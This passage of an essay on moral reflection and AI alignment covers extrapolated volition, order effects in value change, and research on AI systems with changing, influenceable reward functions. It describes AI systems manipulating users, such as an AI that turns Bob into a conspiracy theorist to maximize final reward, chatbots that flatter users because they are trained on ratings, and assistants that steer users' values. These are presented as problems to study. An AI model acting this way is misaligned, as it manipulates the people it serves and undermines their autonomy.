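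The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition is there because people develop their values in company, and a person who reflected alone in a padded cell might turn out very differently. The AI would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. Yudkowsky intends this only as a first step. The AI would also work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might not involve extrapolating anyone's volition.

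Yudkowsky describes three things that can make a volition a poor guide to action:

- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana is spread out over two outcomes.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain if you didn't get it, your volition is muddled. So is that of Bykvist's person who wants to be single when married and married when single.
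- Distance is the difficulty of explaining a volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other volitions, and might never understand the most distant ones.

All three should make the AI less willing to act, especially when acting would push people towards something rather than just protect them from harm. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should keep their options open. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should consult a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

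Disagreement between people also limits what the AI may do. Yudkowsky doesn't want it to decide by simple majority, since a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. But he revised the document as he wrote it, and by the end he regarded these rules as guesses. They might not belong in the AI's first procedure, because they could make it too hard to replace.

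### Would the AI notice that order matters?

These provisions handle order effects only if the AI looks for them. In the lock-in model, compassion starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.7 if the hospice comes before the argument for egoism, or at 0.1 if it comes after. An AI that simulated only the hospice-first order would get 0.7 every time and find no spread. If it weighted both orders by their likelihood for this person, and the hospice had a 95% chance of coming first, it would find very little spread, but it would find a great deal if it weighted them equally. The spread therefore depends on which orders the designer tells the AI to consider and how to weight them, which Yudkowsky's definition leaves open.

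Yudkowsky discusses the order in which the AI takes its own steps. For example, it should first ask whether Fred wants his hatred to count, and then ask what Fred wants. If the first procedure produces no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the AI try one other order of steps and then give up. He doesn't want it to search through every possible order, and he worries more generally about programmers who try procedures until they find one whose results they like. He also insists that the AI must not force agreement where there is none. It may have to report that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

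### Why reflection might end in different places

Carlsmith thinks this could happen even to one person who eventually takes in everything. Ordinary life works this way. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca, and start spending time with libertarians. Unlimited reflection might undo the effects of such accidents, but Carlsmith sees no guarantee that it would.

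Skipping the reflection and asking what a fully informed version of you would want may not help, since there could be many such versions who want different things. They would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines one with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that compute something it can't explain to him. He would rather create a world of happy puppies, but it tells him that would be a terrible mistake. If learning things in one order produced this being, and another order produced one with a different incomprehensible ideal, we couldn't follow their disagreement well enough to judge it.

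Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, places this worry among other views about what morality might be. In simplified form, the six possibilities are:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share the right values.
2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them, but other motives also influence what they end up valuing.
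3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are right and wrong ways to turn a person's emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no right way to do this, but each person's reflection would still settle on one result.
5. Reflection has no single result even for one person, and may depend on the order of philosophical arguments or on whether the person had a cup of coffee first.
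6. There are no facts about what is rational either.

Wei Dai considers all six views plausible. Yudkowsky replied that his own lies between the third and the fourth. On either of those, an AI would have a definite target for each person, though the target might differ between people. On the fifth, extrapolation has no single target even for Ruth alone. Order also matters differently on the third and fourth views. If there are right and wrong ways to reflect, as on the third, one order could be correct, and someone who followed another could settle permanently on the wrong values.

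There may also be no endpoint. The LessWrong comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* (2013) raises the possibility that someone who kept reconsidering the same arguments would move for ever between several reflective equilibria, states in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together and no longer need adjusting. Ruth would do this if she kept rereading her two novels. An AI could then get either answer from her, depending on when it stopped the process.

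### Running the same reflection twice

Lukas Gloor (2022), in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes a thought experiment in which you could find out how much order matters. You have a comfortable place to think, unlimited time, and an AI adviser that can run copies of you in virtual reality. One copy could read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before the blog LessWrong, and another could read them afterwards. You could also vary whether copies first meet effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, in San Francisco or in Oxford. Each copy would write up its conclusions for you to compare. If you trusted one copy enough, you could let it choose your values.

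Gloor suggests that order might matter because people become more attached to their principles each time they get all their views to fit together. Someone who reads Singer first might build a consistent outlook around helping strangers, then adjust everything they read later to fit it. They could still listen to later authors, but they would require more from an argument that threatened this outlook, as in the commitment-based model of preference change.

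If the copies confidently reach very different values, Gloor calls the person's values under-defined, meaning that nothing about the person picks out one set of values as theirs. This comes in degrees, and it matters little if the copies disagree only about questions the person will never face.

The experiment has limits even in imagination. Suppose that one order in twenty leads to very different values. If ten copies were each given an order at random, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them got one of these orders (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). You would need around sixty copies to bring that chance below 5%. You would also have to read the copies' reports in some order, and the first one might shape how you read the rest. If the copies disagreed, you would know that order mattered, but not which copy to believe.

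An AI that ran such experiments could also add order effects. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five language models chose between moral principles in 30 sets of trade-offs. Presenting the same trade-offs in reverse order changed the ranking of the principles, or whether there was a consistent ranking, in 26 of the 30 sets. In one set, a principle fell from first place to second-last. This effect is closer to the bubble gum experiment than to years of reflection, and people's moral choices show similar reversals. But it gives designers good reason to check whether a difference between two simulated reflections comes from the person or from the simulator.

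### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's volitions to agree more than their present opinions do. Some disagreements rest on mistakes about facts. Two brothers, for example, may argue about whether their mother should move into a care home only because they disagree about how often she falls. Others rest on poor thinking, or on impulses people wish they didn't have. Yudkowsky adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side in a conflict wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

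The first two reasons also apply to a single person who reflects in different orders, as Taylor's case of Pete suggested. But they help only with differences that rest on errors. The person at 0.1 may know exactly how hospice patients suffer and still regard their own reaction to that suffering as sentimental.

People who look for what is best may also be more likely to find it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Similarly, a very good future might be a narrow target that people could still hit. The comparison is encouraging if there is something to aim at, but two people who disagree about compassion may have no test equivalent to seeing whether a machine leaves the ground.

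Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful about full convergence, in which most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on attitudes, it may be too alien to motivate people. If there isn't, people with different starting points seem unlikely to arrive at the same very specific values. They think it more plausible that some people will converge and then trade with the rest, but warn that threats and extortion could destroy much of what this achieves.

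A computer model supports the same conclusion. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach reflective equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, it was surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The model shows that everyone can reach an equilibrium without reaching the same one, though it can't show what people would actually do.

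These two works compare different people, whereas order-dependence concerns one person on different routes. The questions are closely related because, once the first input has taken someone to 0.7 or 0.1, the two versions of that person differ as much as two strangers might, and anything that prevents strangers from agreeing could prevent the versions from agreeing too. But the versions share a body, a childhood and most of their memories, so they have more to appeal to when they argue. Nobody has watched people reflect for centuries, so we don't know whether the differences or the shared history would matter more. The versions would probably agree about a good deal, such as the badness of pointless pain, but are much less likely to agree about everything.

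Gloor argues that betting on convergence works only for people who have no firm convictions yet. The case for the bet is that a person who trusts reflection gains a great deal if all good reflection leads to the same place, and loses nothing if it doesn't, because then no result is better than another. But Ruth already cares about strangers, and she would lose something she considers worth keeping if she deferred to a process that might have made her an egoist or an altruist depending on its order.

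### Five ways to handle two endpoints

Suppose Omar, an engineer, asks an AI to manage his savings according to the values he would have after reflection. He fits the lock-in model, so the AI finds two endpoints, 0.7 and 0.1. The AI's designer has at least five options.

The AI could require the same result in any order. It would then have no answer for Omar, and would have to stop or find another procedure. The designer could replace the year in the hospice with a week, and the argument with a milder one, so that he ends at 0.4 either way. The new procedure is commutative, but only because neither experience is strong enough to change his mind about the other. If the year in the hospice would have taught him something that a week can't, the designer has made the two orders agree by preventing him from learning it.

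The AI could average the endpoints, which gives (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. Neither version of Omar holds this value. It equals his starting value because the two inputs are equally strong, so the AI would act as if he had never reflected. If the hospice added 0.5, the endpoints would be 0.9 and 0.1, with an average of 0.5. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each order. If Omar is four times as likely to meet the hospice first, and the AI weights the endpoints by likelihood, the result is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

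The AI could act only where the endpoints agree. Suppose each possible gift has a threshold, and Omar supports the gift if his compassion is at least that high. Paying for a neighbour's emergency surgery has a threshold of 0.1, so both versions of Omar support it. Giving a tenth of his savings to the hospice has a threshold of 0.5, so only the version at 0.7 does. The AI pays for the surgery and leaves the second gift undecided, along with every other gift whose threshold is above 0.1 and no higher than 0.7. Yudkowsky suggests something close to this when he describes the AI as giving humanity emergency first aid and leaving it to decide its own future. But while the AI waits, the hospice gets nothing, which is the outcome the version at 0.1 wanted.

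The AI could follow the path Omar actually takes. It would leave the larger decisions to him, help him with whatever he currently values, and accept the values he ends up with. This keeps him in charge of his own values, but it means accepting the effects of accidents. If he happens to hear the argument for egoism on a podcast the month before he was going to volunteer, he ends at 0.1. The AI also can't avoid influencing him, because its conversations with him are part of his path. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such an influence even from short conversations.

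Finally, the AI could treat both endpoints as acceptable and act on either. Yudkowsky takes this attitude to a similar problem, in which different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He is willing to accept any of them as long as the resulting world is a good place to live, and he notes that humanity's future may depend on small accidents anyway, such as a bird singing outside a programmer's window. But his condition rules out some endpoints by a standard independent of them. Without such a condition, the AI still needs a way to choose between Omar's endpoints. If it picks whichever is easier to satisfy, it might always choose 0.1, because Omar would then care less about other people. Drawing lots would avoid this bias, but it wouldn't show what Omar values.

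### What would have to be true about value

Whether any of these options is right depends partly on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants or would want. For each option, the table gives an assumption that would justify it on either view.

| Option | If moral truth is independent of attitudes | If value depends on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Require the same result in any order | the procedure that passes is also a good guide to the truth | a procedure unaffected by order has a special claim to speak for the person |
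| Average | the endpoints are about equally wrong in opposite directions | each possible self has an equal claim |
| Act only on agreement | the endpoints are unlikely to share a mistake | something is valuable for a person only if they would value it after any good reflection |
| Follow the actual path | living through things is the best way to learn the truth, or it is important in itself that people direct their own lives | a person's real history and choices make their values their own |
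| Accept every endpoint | the endpoints are equally good | the result of any good reflection has full authority |

If there is a truth about how much compassion Omar should have, at least one endpoint is wrong, unless the truth allows a range that includes both. Order-dependence is then a fault in the method, as it would be in a thermometer whose reading depended on which room it was in before. Averaging the endpoints can still be sensible. Suppose the AI thinks the correct value is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1, and the harm of an error equals its square. Acting on 0.4 has an expected harm of 0.3² = 0.09, while acting on either endpoint has an expected harm of 0.6²/2 = 0.18. But if every error is equally harmful, 0.4 is worse than either endpoint because it is certain to be wrong.

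A designer who believes in such a truth should also want to know why the endpoints differ. The tests for manipulation discussed earlier might show that the argument for egoism persuades only people who have never met anyone who was dying, which would be a reason to trust 0.7. Each of the five options treats the endpoints as just two numbers and leaves out this kind of information, even though it might show that one endpoint is much more credible than the other.

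If value depends on attitudes, there may be no fact about which of the two endpoints is right. Gloor compares morality on this view to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter have good reason to train differently, but both are fit and neither is mistaken about what fitness is. This makes accepting every endpoint more attractive. But the comparison suits Omar's choice of career better than his compassion. Taking up sprinting would not require anyone else to sprint, whereas the hospice and its patients depend on which endpoint the AI picks.

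Acting on agreement is the easiest option to defend when we don't know which view is correct. On the first view, agreement between people who reflected in different orders is some evidence that they are right, as with Mill's judges. It is weaker evidence if something has misled them all, such as a novel that persuades everyone in any order. On the second view, agreement identifies the values that don't depend on accident. Carlsmith thinks there would be a fair amount of agreement, since hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks. An AI could safely rule out many actions on this basis, but it could settle far fewer of the questions people argue about.

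### Choosing when nothing settles the answer

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values. He imagines someone who has full information and believes they should do whatever they would do with full information. When they try to predict what they would do, they realize that they would try to do what they should, which is whatever they would do. The reasoning is circular, and more facts can't help because they already have them all. At some point they have to decide without trying to match an existing standard.

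This applies even if reflection converges. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to accept that self's values. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. On this view, Omar could learn about both of his endpoints and choose 0.7 because that is the man he wants to be. The order of his experiences would still explain how he came to face the choice, but it wouldn't determine what he chose.

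Gloor largely agrees, but thinks that people also discover some of their values. Someone who has never heard a good argument about animal suffering probably has something to learn before forming firm convictions about it. But a person who delays every conviction until reflection is complete is still making a choice, because they have decided to trust the procedure more than their present judgment, and they must make many further decisions about how to set it up. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own proposal. He doubts that a single unifying moral theory exists to be discovered, so he expects people will have to find the answer by making the decision. If people only knew how to consult their extrapolated volition, the AI would find nothing in that volition except people consulting it.

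One difficulty with relying on choice is that the choice also depends on what the chooser has already experienced. Omar will probably choose 0.7 if he decides after the hospice and 0.1 if he decides after the argument. He could decide at 0.4, before either has affected him, but that is when he knows least about the options. Reading honest reports from both versions of himself would help, if he can still take both seriously.

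The second is that Omar's choice doesn't affect only him. It may be up to him what sort of man he becomes, but that doesn't entitle an AI to treat hospice patients however he decides. This matters much more when the AI acts for billions of people, most of whom have made no such choice and many of whom would choose differently. If people create their values partly by choosing, an AI that computes one endpoint and builds the world around it has made the choice for them, even if it predicts their choice perfectly. An AI that left the choice to them could still prevent disasters that nearly everyone would reject, and keep both the hospice and the argument available to people. It would also have to let them go on disagreeing about how much they owe to strangers, and strangers who needed help in the meantime would suffer much of the resulting harm.

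## An AI assistant whose user's moral judgments are changing

An AI assistant that serves one person for years can learn what they value now and update as they change, without having to calculate where their reflection would end. But some changes of mind come from tiredness or distraction, and the assistant's own advice will cause others, so its designer has to decide which changes it should follow.

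### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral judgments vary over a few days. They showed participants pairs of invented patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Participants learned eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, how much they used to drink, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

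People departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when a pair was a close call by their own standards, and when they took more of the facts into account.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). For 153 people, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were relatively unstable. A neural network trained on the answers of someone in this group had an error rate on new pairs about 16 percentage points higher than one trained on someone stable in both ways. Predictions for this group also tended to get worse with time. When the researchers trained a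 network on a single session and tested it on later ones, errors clearly increased in three of the four sessions they tried.

Keswani and colleagues found patterns in these changes, which suggests that an assistant shouldn't treat them all as errors and average them away. The more consistent half of the participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and stopped reading the rest, in which case an assistant should go by their earlier answers. But if judging so many cases had taught them what they thought mattered, it should go by the later ones. People whose priorities kept shifting may not have formed a view yet, and an assistant might do best to keep asking them. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and that an assistant also needs to know people's reasons. Better prediction alone would not solve this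 problem, since a more powerful model could predict the answers people gave because they were tired as accurately as the ones they had thought through.

The study provides little evidence about deeper changes. It lasted at most two weeks and didn't test the effect of an experience such as caring for a relative on dialysis. The researchers also shuffled the pairs each time, so the results show that judgments were unstable but not that the order of the pairs affected them.

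### A reward that the assistant can change

Engineers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores its actions, and the system learns to earn the highest total score. The function is supposed to represent what a person wants, and it usually stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their framework is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, and it has five parts:

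M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each state θ includes anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions available to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world and the person's mind move from s and θ to s′ and θ′ if the AI takes action a.
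- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

Since T includes θ, the AI's actions can change the person who scores them. That person can score the same action differently in different states of mind, so telling the AI to maximize the person's reward is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which state of mind to use.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He gives these scores:

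| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts twice. The total score for the two actions depends on whether we use the scores Bob would give them at the start, when each one happens, or at the end.

| AI's two actions | Initial scores | Scores at the time | Final scores |
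|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| nothing, show | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| show, nothing | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| show, show | −200 | 0 | 200 |

If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories twice, he rates the first action −100 when it happens and the second 100, for a total of 0. Looking back as a conspiracy theorist, he rates both actions 100.

An AI that maximizes final scores will therefore convert Bob, but one that maximizes either of the other totals will leave him alone. If there is a third action, an AI that maximizes his scores at the time will also convert him, because −100 + 100 + 100 is 100, while doing nothing three times gives 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and never change back. If the AI can get a higher average score after the change than is possible without it, maximizing scores at the time will favour causing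 the change, provided the AI plans far enough ahead.

### What different objectives favour

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | the person at the start | may hold them to their starting values |
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | may make them easier to please |
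| Final reward | the person at the end | favours any influence that the final self rates highly enough |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | gives up on helping them improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they change | may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | the person now, looking one step ahead | may favour clickbait that disappoints them later |
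| Privileged reward | one chosen version of the person | somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | every version the person could become | may allow only inaction |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximizing real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers come closer to maximizing final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Extrapolated volition would be a privileged reward.

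Using the person's initial scores also has risks, though it may look safest because the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, this objective favours keeping him one, and drawing him back if he recovers. It can also favour changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that uses his initial scores will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he gets.

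A designer could also combine the scores by giving each state of mind a fixed weight, much as Pettigrew weights a person's selves. If natural Bob gets weight w and the conspiracy theorist gets 1 − w, each step of doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step of showing conspiracy theories is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Showing them is better whenever w is below about 0.65. So with equal weights, the AI would convert Bob, partly because the conspiracy theorist has stronger feelings.

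ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", combines the scores more cautiously. It allows a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. If several plans pass, the AI must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his natural self rates it 20 and every other plan −90 or less. The rule protects him from conversion, but it also lets any version of Bob the AI could produce veto a plan. If the conspiracy theorist would object to accurate news, the AI could not show it to natural Bob either.

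Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she will have more energy and be glad it did. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Explaining the difference requires knowing something about how each change happens, such as whether Diana asked for a trainer and can switch it off. Ammann's account of legitimate change requires this kind of information.

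Later work has added some of what the framework leaves out. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, and what the AI does from how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and propose that an AI should improve people's lives within limits on how it may change those people. One limit is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end. The conspiracy theorist would easily meet this requirement, so Bob's protection would have to come from the proposal's calls for people's beliefs to stay well grounded and for limits on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran present their account as a sketch, so it isn't yet clear how an AI would measure any of this.

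### Falling behind a changing society

Bob's AI changes him too much. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, that a personal assistant keeps people as they were. In their model, V is a list of numbers that stands for a user's values, M is the assistant's record of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the user best in their society as it now is. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the model updates V and M at each step as follows:

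M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

The learning rate λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and w is how quickly the user learns from the world around them. The authors call α alignment strength, but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record. If society changes at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind it by a constant distance:

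(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Suppose that v is 0.002 and w is 0.05. A user whom the assistant doesn't influence trails by 0.04. If α and λ are both 0.1, the user trails by 0.08. Raising α to 0.5 increases this to 0.24, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 0.08. An influential assistant therefore does much less harm if it updates quickly.

The paper's monotonicity theorem also covers the tasks that the user hands over to the assistant, which works from its own record and so lags even further behind. For one user in a society that changes at a steady speed, the combined error of user and assistant always increases with α, so no fixed positive amount of influence is best and any reduction helps. This follows directly from how Tomašev and colleagues set up the model. The record contains only the user's past values, and society keeps moving in one direction, so a pull towards the record is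 always backwards. The theorem doesn't show that an assistant does harm by understanding its user well, since a higher λ makes its record more accurate.

Users in the model might also not notice the problem, because they decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them, and the distance between V and M settles at v/λ, whatever α is. A more influential assistant therefore seems to fit its user just as well, even though both are further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in society, strongly influenced users stayed far behind and kept relying on their assistants. An assistant that hides the mismatch by flattering users makes the trap harder to escape.

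In these equations, the outcome the paper calls value lock-in is usually a long delay. As long as λ and w are above zero, two users who start with different values and live in the same society will eventually reach the same values. The effect is permanent only if the assistant never updates. In that case, with α at 0.5 and w at 0.05, a user would move only an eleventh of the way towards their society's new values and stop there.

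Whether moving more slowly is bad depends on where society is going. The model assumes that E is the right place to be, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge as a serious limitation. If a society is abandoning human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values may protect them. The same assumption weakens the paper's main remedy, which is to reduce the assistant's influence when its user is far from E. An assistant could do this only if it could estimate which values its user ought to be moving towards.

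Tomašev and colleagues also warn, citing Paul, that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from transformative experiences. Suppose a hospice near Omar, the engineer from the previous section, is looking for volunteers. He has never shown interest in such work, so his assistant doesn't mention the appeal. He would have had no complaint about this, and he never finds out what the work might have taught him. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the equations, in which values only drift and no experience suddenly changes how a person judges everything else.

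### Better informed or only different?

Tomašev and colleagues assume that the new values are better, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that they may not be better in any sense. The paper accepts that some preferences change because people learn facts, discover what they enjoy, or think more carefully. An assistant can handle such changes by trying to satisfy the preferences its user would have if they were better informed. But people also change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation. The paper calls this genuine value change, and holds that it does not make a person's preferences more informed or rational.

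If that is right, an assistant has no reason to treat Omar's values after a year in the hospice as an improvement. But the year would also teach him things, as transformative experiences do by Paul's definition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that whatever Omar learned counts as ordinary learning, and that their claim covers only the rest of the change. That is consistent, but it makes the claim much less surprising, because the rest is by definition whatever didn't come from learning or reasoning. It would also be hard for an assistant to work out how much of Omar's new generosity came from understanding what dying people need and how much from spending a year among generous colleagues. The kidney study suggests that his choices alone would not reveal this.

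Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow an ideal of good assistance, which society would have to agree on, rather than a person's preferences. A good assistant admits that it is uncertain what its user values. When the user faces a choice between options that are hard to compare, it helps them understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It allows their values to grow and change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them, and it may refuse to help them harm other people. This seems closer to what most people would want than any of the eight objectives. But it still requires distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to do that.

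In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to draw part of that distinction by recording more than preferences. A preference ranking can show that someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or social pressure. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick" models of value, which would also represent why people hold their values and how those values fit together. When someone says they want to live healthily, an assistant with such a model might ask what they care about, and learn that it is having energy and enjoying exercise, not good test results. The models are meant to distinguish a change that the person would endorse after reflection from one caused by drift, outside pressure or manipulation. Like Taylor, whose work they draw on, Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value can improve on an old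 one by correcting an error or omission.

One working method is moral graph elicitation, in which an AI model interviews people about a difficult case. One question was how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who at first wanted it to quote the Bible found on reflection that they cared about her being able to talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone who followed one value in that situation would become wiser by following another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair.

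Thick models would help with Bob and Diana. Diana may want to be fit even when she is too tired to move, so nudging her serves a value she already has. Bob presumably wants his beliefs to be true, so deceiving him goes against one of his. Thick models would help less with Omar. After the hospice he would say he had corrected his indifference to strangers, and after the argument for egoism he would say he had corrected his sentimentality. The participants who decide which change makes a person wiser also have standards that depend on their own histories, and a process they consider fair can still give the wrong answer.

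An assistant that asks people for their reasons may also suggest reasons to them. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They make this point about values recorded as plain text, but it also applies to interviews conducted by an AI. They list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

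### What the user meets first

Suppose Omar tells his assistant that he wants to think about how much he owes other people, and asks where to start. The assistant has found the hospice's appeal for volunteers and a podcast that makes the case for egoism. If the lock-in model is right about him, whichever he starts with will determine his final view. The assistant can describe both honestly and recommend both, but it has to put one first.

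Objectives that compare an AI's plan with inaction are hard to apply here. If the assistant refuses to answer, Omar will probably take whichever option a search engine lists first. We could instead ask what he would have come across if he had never had an assistant, but nobody can say after he has used one for ten years. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is difficult to define in practice, and recommend more caution where defining it is especially hard.

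Even asking Omar what he thinks can affect him. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that the order of survey questions changes people's answers, and they note that some researchers explain this with models in which measurements do not commute. If the assistant asks Omar what he owes his family before asking what he owes strangers, he may give a different answer about strangers, and the assistant may then choose what he reads to suit that answer.

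The assistant could choose the order at random, which would at least stop its makers from steering him, or tell him that the order may matter and let him decide. It could also ask for his reasons before each step and record them in his own words. If he later dismisses the podcast as an excuse for selfishness, the assistant could remind him that he once thought it raised a good question. He might still dismiss it, but he would have to explain what had changed.

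A company with millions of users could learn more than any of them could alone. With their consent, it could run the test for manipulation suggested earlier by swapping the order for some of them, and it could warn new users about items that make people dismiss what comes later. But the same data would show the company how to produce whichever values suited it. It could even do this unintentionally. If it rewards its assistant for high user ratings, and people who hear the podcast first give higher ratings because a less compassionate life is easier to arrange, then training will favour playing the podcast first. The company would not see the problem in the ratings, because users would be rating by standards the assistant had helped form.
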